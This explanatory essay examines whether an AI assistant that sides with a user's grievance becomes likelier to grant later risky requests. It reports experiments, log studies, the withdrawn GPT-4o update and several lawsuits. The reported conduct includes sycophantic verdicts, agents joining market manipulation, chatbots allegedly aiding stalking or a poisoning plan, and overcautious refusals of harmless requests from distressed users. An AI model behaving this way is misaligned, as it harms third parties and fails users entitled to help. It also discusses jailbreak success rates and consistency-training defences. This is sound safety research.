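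| UBS's wording | Went along by trading | Agreed in words on days without trading |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 20% |
| Loss | 25% | 80% |
| Gain | 10% | 13% |
| Blame | 33% | 69% |
| Credit | 18% | 28% |

UBS's wording, like Mara's complaint, comes from the party making the request and gives the agent a reason to sympathise or feel responsible. The table is therefore evidence about the effect of a complaint, not of the agent's own agreement.

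At the 300 requests where the agent could trade, it agreed in words 33 times and traded 55 times, but did both only twice. If agreeing and trading were unrelated, we would expect it to do both about six times (33 × 55 / 300). With the loss wording, the agent often agreed and then didn't trade, while with the blame wording it traded 20 times and never agreed in words.

This is partly because the agent often sent no message on trading days, and a missing message doesn't count as agreement. But across all the experiments, the agent still agreed in words less often when it went along with a request (7%) than when it didn't (10%). Anyone testing Mara's assistant should therefore count the addresses it finds and the threats it writes, rather than infer them from how supportive it sounds.

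A better clue was whether the agent mentioned the misconduct in its reasoning without being asked. It never did so for the 55 requests it complied with, but it did for 52 of the other 245. When Margolin asked it directly whether a request was market manipulation, its answers were about the same for the requests it complied with and those it didn't.

### Agreement already in the transcript

Margolin also changed what the agent appeared to have said earlier, which comes closer to testing the licensing effect. In one experiment, the transcript presented the real Deutsche Bank trader's messages as the agent's own, while UBS's wording stayed neutral.

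| Inherited messages | Went along by trading | Agreed in words on days without trading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15% |
| 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 15 | 17% | 39% |
| 45 | 12% | 36% |

The longer records more than doubled verbal agreement, but the agent's trades didn't change reliably.

A later analysis seems to contradict this. Margolin returned to saved moments in other simulations, rewrote the agent's earlier replies without changing its past trades, and measured the probability that its next order would favor UBS. Replacing each earlier refusal with a cooperative reply from another simulation raised this probability by 3.5 points. Replacing all the agent's earlier chat replies with scripted messages agreeing with UBS raised it by 14.6 points. Margolin concludes that a record of cooperation makes the agent cooperate more if the record is in the agent's own voice, but not if it is in a human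 trader's.

Voice may well matter, because the trader wrote banter such as "haha yes we need to bust it", and some models can tell when they didn't write an earlier reply. But the scripted replies had the largest effect, and the agent hadn't written those either, so authorship can't be the whole explanation.

The sample size may explain more. The experiment on inherited messages ran only ten simulations per condition, so it couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than roughly 15 to 25 points and could easily have missed an effect of 14.6 points.

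The two measures also differ. The experiment counted the trades the agent chose after its own reasoning, while the analysis supplied a fixed, neutral line of reasoning and measured the probability of each order. In neutral conversations, that probability averaged 18.3%, but the agent had complied with only 5% of the requests. A change in the probability may therefore produce a smaller change in trades, or none.

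Finally, the saved moments came from simulations in which UBS used loaded wording and a second bank urged the agent on, so agreement might strengthen pressure that is already there and do little without it. When UBS's wording gave the agent credit, the agent went along 40% of the time with the second bank present and 18% without it. Adding the second bank had no reliable effect with the other wordings.

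The rewritten transcripts closely match the comparison that defines the licensing effect, because only the agent's replies change. But the scripted replies agreed to a plan, as if Mara's assistant had told her to go ahead and scare him. Some of the replies they replaced were refusals, so the 14.6-point difference partly reflects removing those refusals. Endorsing Mara's complaint, rather than only acknowledging it, would probably have a smaller effect.

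Loaded wording earlier in the conversation raised compliance more than loaded wording in UBS's latest request. When both were neutral, the probability that the agent complied was 18.3%. Loaded wording in the latest request alone raised it to between 24.6% and 29.7%, and loaded wording in the earlier conversation alone raised it to an average of 40.7%. The earlier conversation included UBS's messages and the agent's replies and trades, so agreement can account for only part of the larger rise.

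Margolin's results may not hold for other models. Ministral 3 14B, another small model, complied with 27% of requests under neutral wording and between 13% and 33% under the other wordings, with no clear effect of wording. But its early choices seemed to persist. In five neutral simulations, three copies declined the first request and never complied later, while the two that accepted it complied with 83% and 50% of all requests. All five received the same messages from UBS, so their first choices must have differed by chance. However, accepting the first request meant making a trade, so this is closer to the effect of earlier help than of an endorsement.

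The manuscript is also unfinished. Its main results come from one small model in one market. Wording had most of its effect on the first two requests, but UBS always made its requests in the same order, so we can't tell whether the effect faded or the later requests were harder to accept.

### How distress can reduce help

Emotional language can also make a model less helpful. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 512 requests, half of them harmless, and put either a calm or a distressed opening before each one without changing the request itself. A calm opening might be "I remain composed as I put this into words", and a distressed one "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety as I put this into words".

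On harmless requests set aside for testing, the user's distress raised the refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. The refusal rate for harmful requests didn't change consistently, but the models already refused nearly all of those. In one case, Llama told a calm user how to write a story that resembles a deception, but refused the same request from a distressed user and suggested seeing a mental health professional.

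Llama gave a real answer to 98 of 128 harmless requests with a distressed opening, and Qwen to 110. The remaining replies included refusals, but some offered only sympathy and didn't address the request, so a grader who looked only for refusals would have missed them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, whose models refused less when pushed towards excitement, since anxiety is also a state of high arousal. This may be because a distressed message resembles those for which developers train models to recommend professional help. The wording could trigger that response even if excitement alone makes a model more compliant.

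Margolin found a similar contrast within a single model. When Margolin added an internal state derived from emotional text just before one direct request, the agent sold as UBS wanted in 37 of 40 replies, compared with 1 of 10 without it. But when a state of loss or blame was kept on throughout a simulation, the agent refused all 60 requests in words and called them collusion, manipulation or a crime. Its accusations stayed in the transcript, which may have helped keep it refusing. An agent's earlier words could therefore make it either more or less compliant.

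The distressed users in *EmoRSS* were anxious and blamed nobody, so a grievance could have a different effect. If the result also applies to grievances, an assistant might refuse to help Mara with the demand letter because she is distressed, even though it has no good reason to.

Mentioning distress could also distort a test of the licensing effect. "You sound worn out and angry" draws attention to her feelings just before she makes the request, while "You did nothing wrong" does not. If mentioning distress lowers compliance, an endorsement would appear to raise compliance even if it had no effect. An experimenter could check this by adding a third reply that mentions neither her feelings nor who was at fault, such as "Thank you for explaining what happened."

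## Grievances in real conversations

People do bring complaints like Mara's to chatbots, and there are records of some of what happens next. Developers hold the logs of millions of conversations, and several plaintiffs have accused a chatbot of siding with a user against someone the user went on to harass or attack. Unlike the experiments, these records come from real disputes. But nobody controlled what the assistant said, so it is hard to tell from them what effect its agreement had.

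### A week of conversations with Claude

The broadest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. No person read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those with little bearing on the study, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe" and summarised the worrying ones. The researchers then grouped similar summaries into clusters.

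The ratings concern what the researchers call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads people to believe false things, make moral judgments that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

| Kind of risk | What typically happens | Conversations behind the clusters | Usual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a doubtful belief | 7,200 | Escalates |
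| Value judgment distortion | The assistant rules on who is good or bad | 7,883 | Stable |
| Action distortion | The assistant writes the user's messages or makes their decisions | 13,172 | Stable |

(The clusters cover conversations rated moderate or severe.)

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least moderate risk of some kind.

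These figures don't estimate e, the share of complaints that a model endorses. A single "he wronged you" would probably rate as mild at most, and models produce such statements far more often than once in 1,300 conversations.

The ratings are also rough. On 350 test ratings from 50 conversations, Opus chose the same level as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

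### Verdicts on spouses, colleagues and rivals

In one cluster, the assistant confirmed users' stories of persecution by relatives, colleagues or government agencies. It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users' stories grew more elaborate with each confirmation. In other clusters, it called spouses abusive or narcissistic and colleagues toxic without having heard from them, and the users resigned, cut off contact or planned separations.

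In the cluster on abusive spouses, some users corrected the assistant or expressed mixed feelings, and it typically took this as a sign that they were playing down the abuse. If Mara wrote that her partner might have meant to pay the money back, an assistant like this would tell her to stop making excuses for him. Models in experiments often dropped their verdicts after an objection, but those objections usually came with an argument or another model's answer, while these came from users who were wavering.

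The cluster closest to Mara's case covers legal disputes, workplace conflicts and plans for dealing with opponents. The assistant called people "monsters" and praised confrontational tactics with phrases like "kill shot". Users then cited its descriptions to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbors, family members and business opponents. So in real conversations, an assistant does sometimes both endorse a user's grievance and approve the user's plan. It is unclear from the summary which came first, or whether the assistant would have approved the same plans if it hadn't taken the user's side.

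Some users acted on the assistant's responses. In one severe cluster about marriages, users reported sending the assistant's drafts word for word. Another cluster contains about 50 cases in which people sent partners, exes or relatives messages that the assistant had written or coached, and often regretted it at once ("It wasn't me", in one summary). About 50 other users came to believe conspiracy theories and similar stories. Some of them sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most of the 50 still believed the story when the conversation ended.

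Across the whole sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that one had done something that didn't fit their values. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably minimums, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report how things turned out.

Much of this help was with requests that assistants rarely refuse. An assistant will draft a breakup message for nearly anyone, so drafting one after calling the partner toxic is little evidence of a licensing effect. The clusters are better evidence of a different effect, in which the assistant's endorsement changes what the user wants to do.

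If there were a licensing effect, with each endorsement making the assistant more willing to help with something worse, the conversations in which it wrote people's messages should have escalated. Most were stable, although a substantial number did escalate. This is only weak evidence, because the ratings measure how much users handed over to the assistant, not how harmful their requests were.

The method also removed some of the conversations most relevant to this question. The first model discarded any in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not want such users empowered. If Mara had written that she wanted to terrify her partner, her conversation might never have reached the second model.

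The quoted phrases also need some caution because they are illustrative, not verbatim. A language model wrote them as part of its summaries, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the new version as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". With Mara, it would have been quicker to share her anger at her partner and to tell her to act on it.

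According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse.

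The standard tests had looked good, and the users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the new version anyway.

Ratings of Claude fit this account. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which people had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which people had acted against their values were rated much lower, but this is partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs used to identify them.

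A thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, so we can't tell how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. It may also be a worse training signal than the ones developers usually rely on. Sharma and colleagues had a standard preference model, a program trained to predict which reply is better, choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts. Its choices didn't change the share of disempowering replies much.

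After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. Its later models seem less likely to find every narrator blameless, since GPT-5 cleared both narrators in the paired Reddit disputes much less often than GPT-4o did.

By contrast, the share of Claude's rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It increased sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain all of it, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models made fewer obvious mistakes,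 fewer people may have complained about them, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

### Three lawsuits

In the cases below, everything about ChatGPT's conduct is the plaintiff's allegation.

A woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026. In *Complaint*, Doe (2026) describes how her ex-boyfriend asked GPT-4o to interpret their breakup and decide who was to blame. She alleges that it treated him as the injured party and her concern for his mental health as manipulation. It then wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of a clinical assessment, and one gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. She alleges that he sent such material to her family, friends and business contacts, and later threatened her.

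OpenAI had closed the man's account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", then restored it the next day. When Doe reported him in November, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing more. According to the complaint, the authorities arrested him in January 2026 on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and he was later found incompetent to stand trial.

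OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). It also said it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and guide people towards real-world support.

On 13 April, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order protected Doe temporarily and did not decide what ChatGPT had caused. Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer, told the Daily Journal that he thought her claim over the reports was legally viable but knew of no earlier case that had tested such a claim against an AI company.

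Even if Doe's account is right, the case doesn't fit the pattern of an endorsement followed by a request. Each report he sent to her family was itself the verdict that he was in the right, so the endorsement and the help came together. It is as if Mara had asked for a statement to the clients in her first message and the assistant had taken her side by writing it.

The complaint also quotes a July 2025 email to Doe, in which the man wrote that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" and now rated him "level 10 in sanity". He credited the change to thousands of hours of his own input. If that is true, the model did not agree with him about everything at first, and he kept going until it did.

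The second case has a clearer sequence. In November 2026, James Gates sued OpenAI over what he alleges was his wife's plan to kill him. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, ChatGPT allegedly first reinforced her belief that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing, then drew up a plan.

Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him* reports that the complaint describes ChatGPT as an "echo chamber" for his wife's suspicions about him. She later asked about a poison, saying she wanted to protect herself in case he used it on her. ChatGPT allegedly answered her questions and, in reply to one, told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

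Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. Her lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

Even if the complaint is accurate, the model may have helped for some reason other than its earlier agreement with her. The alleged reply praises the reason she gave for asking. A model that had never discussed her marriage might also have helped when given that reason, just as an assistant might give Mara an address because she mentions a lawsuit. A simple check would be to ask the same version of the model the same questions in a new conversation.

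The third suit concerns a user's beliefs more than any help ChatGPT gave him. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). If so, the harm came from how ChatGPT's agreement affected Soelberg, and a licensing effect need not have been involved.

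Daily Pioneer reports that AI companies in pending cases of this kind have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech and not subject to product liability law. They have also denied direct responsibility for users' crimes.

### Who leaves a record

Lawsuits begin with a harm, so they leave out conversations in which agreement did no harm. If an assistant tells a thousand people that their exes wronged them, and 990 of them feel heard and no harm follows, none of those 990 conversations will reach a court. Agreement may well calm some people, even though participants in the experiments who were told they were right were less willing on average to make amends.

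Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion if its rate matched Claude's. At that scale, we can't infer from three lawsuits how often endorsing a grievance ends in harm, or whether harm is rarer after a neutral reply.

The plaintiffs also see only some of what the chatbot wrote. Doe states in her complaint that she has no direct access to the logs. In *Declaration of Jane Doe*, Doe (2026) explains that she knows many of the chats because her ex-boyfriend sent them to her or copied her on emails that contained them. A man making a case against his ex would be more likely to forward the report that scored him 96% than a reply telling him to leave her alone.

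Complete logs would solve that problem, but people who seek agreement may also be the people who ask for more. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a developer examines 2,000 conversations that begin with a grievance. Half come from determined users, who want to get back at someone, and half from users who mainly want advice.

The determined users press for agreement, and the assistant endorses their grievance 80% of the time. Half of them go on to make a borderline request, and the assistant grants half of those requests, perhaps because these users have prepared a good reason. The assistant endorses the other users' grievances 30% of the time. Only 10% of these users make a borderline request, and the assistant grants 30% of those requests. Within each group, the assistant's earlier reply doesn't affect whether users make a borderline request or whether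 the assistant grants it.

| | Assistant endorsed the grievance | Assistant didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,100 | 900 |
| Borderline requests | 430 | 170 |
| Requests granted | 209 | 71 |
| Share of requests granted | 49% | 42% |

The gap is 7 points, as large as the licensing effect in the invented table for Mara, although the true effect in this example is zero. If the developer compared whole conversations instead of requests, the gap would grow to 11 points, because 19% of conversations with an endorsement ended in borderline help, compared with 8% of those without one.

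The error can also go the other way. A user who receives only sympathy might rephrase the request five times until one version works, which would make that neutral reply look riskier than agreement in the logs.

### What the logs would need to contain

The order of requests would help show whether the assistant's endorsement gave Mara the idea of asking for the address. It couldn't have if she asked before she mentioned the theft and told her story only after a refusal. Her story might still have changed the assistant's answer, so the log would need to include both the refused request and the granted one. It would also need any replies she discarded by asking the assistant to try again, since a user can keep doing that until the assistant agrees with her.

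Logs of chat models can capture more of what shaped a reply than records of human conversations can. A friend might side with Mara because of something in her voice, or because he never liked her partner, and no transcript would show it. Whatever led a chat model to endorse one complaint and merely acknowledge another is either in its input or down to chance. A researcher with the complete input, including the developer's hidden instructions and any saved notes about the user, could therefore compare conversations that were alike until the assistant replied. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not have traced a change like the one Doe's ex-boyfriend described, which built up over thousands of hours.

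Few real conversations are alike enough to compare, but a developer could create matching versions of one. It could take a logged conversation up to the borderline request, replace the assistant's endorsement of the grievance with an acknowledgement, and leave the user's messages unchanged. The same version of the model would then answer the request many times in both the original and the edited conversation. Li and colleagues did much the same when they replaced a model's replies with "Acknowledged". Repeating this with a few thousand real grievances would measure the licensing effect directly, without relying on an invented user like Mara.

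It would not show what users would have asked for after a different reply. To learn that, the developer would have to vary the replies that real users receive, and companies already do something similar. OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users before release, as it did with the April 2025 update. If it still has those conversations, it could check whether people with a grievance asked for worse things from the version that fueled their anger than from the one it replaced.

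## Ways to recognise a wrong and still judge each request

Developers don't need to measure the licensing effect before deciding how an assistant should treat a request that follows a complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document about how their models should behave, and parts of both apply to Mara's requests.

### What developers ask of their models

Under the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". If a user gives an opinion along with a question, the assistant may empathize with the reasons for it but shouldn't change its own position just to agree. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer guidance on "false or unsupported premises" among the changes. Mara's claim that her partner emptied the account would presumably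 count as an unsupported premise until she provides a bank statement.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user hates a coworker for typing slowly. OpenAI approves of a reply that acknowledges the frustration ("That sounds frustrating, especially if it slows things down for you") and rejects one that joins in the attack by making fun of the coworker.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) warns against overconfident verdicts based on one side of a story, such as agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. "He took your money and then lied about it" is the same kind of verdict.

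Both companies want their models to use context, which can make a model more or less willing to help. OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. They should describe common shoplifting methods to a shop owner who wants to spot them, but refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could pose as a shop owner, and treats that as misuse by the user rather than a fault in the model.

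In another example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter. The model should do the calculation if the user only mentions a bomb, but refuse if the user wants to build one, because OpenAI considers helping an "implicit endorsement" of the illegal act. So OpenAI accepts that help can imply agreement, but that doesn't mean a model should help whenever it agrees with the user.

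Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains a similar pair of requests. Claude should explain how to reset the password of an online bank account, but not to someone who wants to steal money from their grandmother's account. Because Claude usually can't check who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best overall.

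Under these rules, Mara's earlier messages are relevant. Mentioning a court date would count in her favor, and "I want him to suffer" would count against her. The assistant's own statement, "he wronged you," shouldn't count either way, because it isn't evidence of what she intends.

OpenAI gives context a much smaller role when the request is for a home address. Its models must not give out private information about people, even if it is available online, and one of OpenAI's examples includes home addresses. This rule has "root" authority, so neither developers nor users can switch it off. The rule against sycophancy has only "user" authority, so users can adjust it. Mara could ask ChatGPT to take her side, but it still shouldn't give her the address. It could give her a public business address, which might be enough for her to write to him.

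The request for a frightening message requires more judgment, because the assistant has to decide where a stern warning becomes a threat. OpenAI's models must refuse to help with illegal acts, which rules out a criminal threat, but they may write something harsh about a person if the user explicitly asks and no other rule forbids it. A licensing effect would therefore have more room to influence the response.

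Models don't always follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-based parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied with 72%, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. The prompts were short, everyday conversations with no attempt to trick the model, so we can't infer from these rates whether a model would still protect a home address after ten sympathetic messages.

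### Sympathy without a verdict

The simplest precaution is to acknowledge Mara's feelings without endorsing her side. If the assistant says "That sounds exhausting", it hasn't given a verdict it might later try to stay consistent with, or repeated an allegation it might later mistake for an established fact.

Users may like acknowledgement nearly as much as agreement. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. In the third experiment, attitudes changed mainly because the chatbots presented facts one-sidedly, while people's enjoyment came mainly from being validated. If this also holds for personal disputes, an assistant could keep much of what users enjoy while doing less to harden their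 views. But validation in these experiments may have included telling people they were right, which an acknowledgement leaves out.

An assistant sometimes needs to do more than acknowledge a grievance. If a user says her husband beat her, "That sounds difficult" is evasive. OpenAI warns against false neutrality where there is no moral ambiguity. The assistant could instead say, "What you're describing is assault, and it isn't your fault." This is a clear judgment on the act she describes, and the assistant can make it without knowing whether her description is complete.

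The same approach works for Mara: "If he emptied the account without your agreement, he owes you that money." She gets a straight answer, and the transcript shows what it depends on. The best evidence for this approach is indirect. In the coin-toss experiments, models weighed earlier evidence almost correctly when they first wrote out the counts behind it. Models may therefore find a verdict easier to weigh if it includes its basis than if it only says "he wronged you".

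The condition can disappear over a few messages, so that "if he emptied the account" becomes "the money he took". Avoiding explicit verdicts wouldn't prevent this, since a model that seldom clears people of blame can still accept their framing, as GPT-5 did. The assistant should therefore repeat the condition whenever a request depends on it.

A developer could also instruct the model not to agree too readily, but the results so far are mixed. Such an instruction made Gemini models less sycophantic but led them to refuse or challenge nearly everyone, and asking for candor did little to restrain chatbots trained on validation-seeking users. These instructions target the wrong step, because they affect how the assistant judges Mara's story rather than what it does with that judgment. A better instruction might be "Decide each request on what the user has told you, and give no weight to having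 agreed with them." An experimenter could easily test it by adding it to half of the conversations in a study of the licensing effect.

### Setting the earlier agreement aside

Under that instruction, the assistant imagines that Mara sent the same messages but received only neutral replies. If it would have refused to give her the address in that case, it should refuse now.

When the assistant sets aside its agreement with Mara, it should still consider her complaint. In the invented figures for the address request, setting aside the agreement would lower the chance of help from 41% to 34%, the rate when the assistant only acknowledges the complaint. Lowering it to 20%, the rate for the request alone, would mean disregarding everything Mara had said about why she needs the address.

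A developer could automate this comparison by having an app run the model twice on the same conversation, once with any verdicts removed from the assistant's earlier replies. If the model supplied the address only when it could see that it had endorsed the complaint, the app could use the other answer. The "Acknowledged" experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that removing the verdicts need not make the answers worse. But the second run would take extra computing, and the app would have to keep useful material such as earlier drafts.

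The assistant can also protect itself by looking for a third option besides giving Mara the address and giving her nothing. In the earlier calculation, where the harm was four times the benefit, the assistant should give out the address only if the probability p of a good purpose was above 0.80. Suppose that suggesting a process server gives honest users 90% of the benefit and causes 5% of the harm when the user is dishonest. If the full benefit is worth 1 and the full harm costs 4, the average values are:

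giving the address = p − 4 × (1 − p)

suggesting a process server = 0.9 × p − 0.2 × (1 − p)

At p = 0.78, these come to −0.10 and +0.66. Giving the address is now better only if p exceeds about 0.97. The assistant's mistake of counting its own agreement as evidence raised its estimate to 0.89 at most, so it would now make the right choice anyway. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever the alternative gives honest users most of what they need and is of little use to anyone else.

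### Training a model to ignore its own agreement

Developers can also try to build this habit into the model. For a study of personal guidance, Anthropic randomly sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of those 38,000, but in 25% of the ones about relationships. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

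Anthropic then wrote artificial scenarios about relationships, based on the ways users push Claude towards agreement, such as criticizing its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's guidelines.

Anthropic tested the resulting models by giving them the first part of real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, with the older replies presented as the models' own. It chose this test because Claude "tries to maintain consistency within a conversation", which makes it harder to change direction after a sycophantic start. Here the developer itself is describing something close to the mechanism behind a licensing effect. But Anthropic reports no comparison with a neutral start, and it measured how sycophantic the next reply was rather than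 whether Claude granted a borderline request.

Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and an older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else changed between the models.

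Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, propose a method that could target the licensing effect more directly. They treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as the same kind of failure. In both, an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preferred answer or a role-play that forbids refusing, makes the model respond badly to a prompt it would otherwise handle well. They train the model to respond the same way with the cue as without it.

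In one version, the model answers the plain prompt and then learns to give the same answer when the cue is present. No one has to write an ideal reply. In the other version, the researchers train the model's internal activity instead of its words, by reducing

loss = average of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

Here h is the model's activity while it processes the prompt, and h₀ is the activity of the original, untrained model. The average covers every layer and the text that the two prompts share at the end.

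An early experiment suggested that this could work. The researchers recorded the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, as it read a plain question, then copied that activity into the model as it read the same question with a misleading hint. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. After being trained to produce that activity itself, it avoided sycophancy 64% of the time.

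Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally, but training on words worked much better against jailbreaks. It cut the success rate of one set of attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Training on | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |
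| Words | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

(These are averages over two test sets each, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column rests on fewer than 200 requests, so each figure is uncertain by roughly six to nine points.)

The researchers expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests to the training would fix most of the unnecessary refusals. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

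Their results don't show that sycophancy and jailbreaks have a common cause. They trained against each one separately, and the same method can work on two unrelated problems. In the Qwen experiments, training with an added sycophancy feature cut flattery but hardly changed refusals, which suggests that the two problems are at least partly separate.

To apply the method to Mara's case, a developer would treat the assistant's own endorsement as the cue. The developer would take the model's answer to the address request after it had acknowledged the grievance, then train the model to give the same answer after endorsing the grievance. If the training worked perfectly, the licensing effect would be zero by definition. Irpan and colleagues placed their cues in the prompt, so the method may not work as well on a cue in the model's own earlier reply.

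The plain prompt has to include the complaint too, because a model trained to answer as if Mara had sent only the request would learn that her reasons are irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much. The answer to the plain prompt also has to be good, because if the model already hands out addresses after an acknowledgement, the training would make it do so just as readily after an endorsement.

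### Two replies to the same request

Suppose the assistant has told Mara, "He took your money and then lied about it. You did nothing wrong." She now asks where he lives. Here are two invented replies, line by line.

| Line | Carries the verdict over | Judges the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What he did to you is unforgivable." | "This sounds exhausting, especially with your clients involved." |
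| 2 | "He stole from you, so he has no right to hide." | "On your account, he owes you that money, and you can ask a court to make him pay." |
| 3 | "I'll look up where he lives." | "I won't look up his home address, and I'd say the same whatever he had done." |
| 4 | "You deserve to look him in the eye." | "If you're going to sue, a process server can find him and hand him the papers." |
| 5 | "Then we can work out what you'll say to him." | "I can write the server's instructions now and list the bank records you'll need." |

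In the first reply in line 1, the assistant condemns the partner again before it considers the request. In the second, it recognises the strain Mara is under, and it could say much the same to her partner without contradicting itself.

The main error is in line 2. The first reply treats her allegation as fact, and then treats that fact as cancelling his privacy. It doesn't establish that getting his address is a permissible form of redress, which is the step in the argument for helping that needs the most support. The second reply still takes her complaint seriously, but makes clear that it depends on her account and links it to a remedy that lets her partner respond.

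The refusal in line 3 needs a reason that doesn't imply that Mara is lying. The phrase "Whatever he had done" shows her that the assistant hasn't started to doubt her. The reason also has to be true. An assistant that gives home addresses to people with more moving stories couldn't honestly use that phrase, and OpenAI forbids its models to tell even white lies.

Mara hasn't mentioned wanting to confront her partner, so line 4 of the first reply gives her the idea. The second reply mentions a lawsuit instead, without making her prove that she plans one. This fits OpenAI's rule that a model should never ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse, though it may ask about them to find a better way to help. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model refuses to give out a mayor's personal phone number, then offers to suggest official channels if the user explains why they want to contact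 the mayor.

Both replies offer to do more work in line 5, so the second is no less helpful than the first. If Mara already has the address in her partnership papers, the assistant can also copy it into a court form, because OpenAI allows models to work with private details that users supply.

Mara might answer, "But you said he robbed me." The assistant could reply, "I did, going by what you told me, and I'll help you get the money back." This way, the assistant stays sympathetic and corrects its overconfidence without changing its refusal.

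### What withholding agreement costs

Many people who complain to an assistant have been wronged and need help that can look suspicious. A tenant may want an address for a landlord who is keeping her deposit. In England and Wales, landlords have to give tenants an address for sending notices, so she is entitled to one. A whistleblower may need to name colleagues in a report to a regulator, and someone applying for a protective order may have to tell the court where the other person can be found. An assistant that became more cautious whenever a user complained about someone would fail all of these users.

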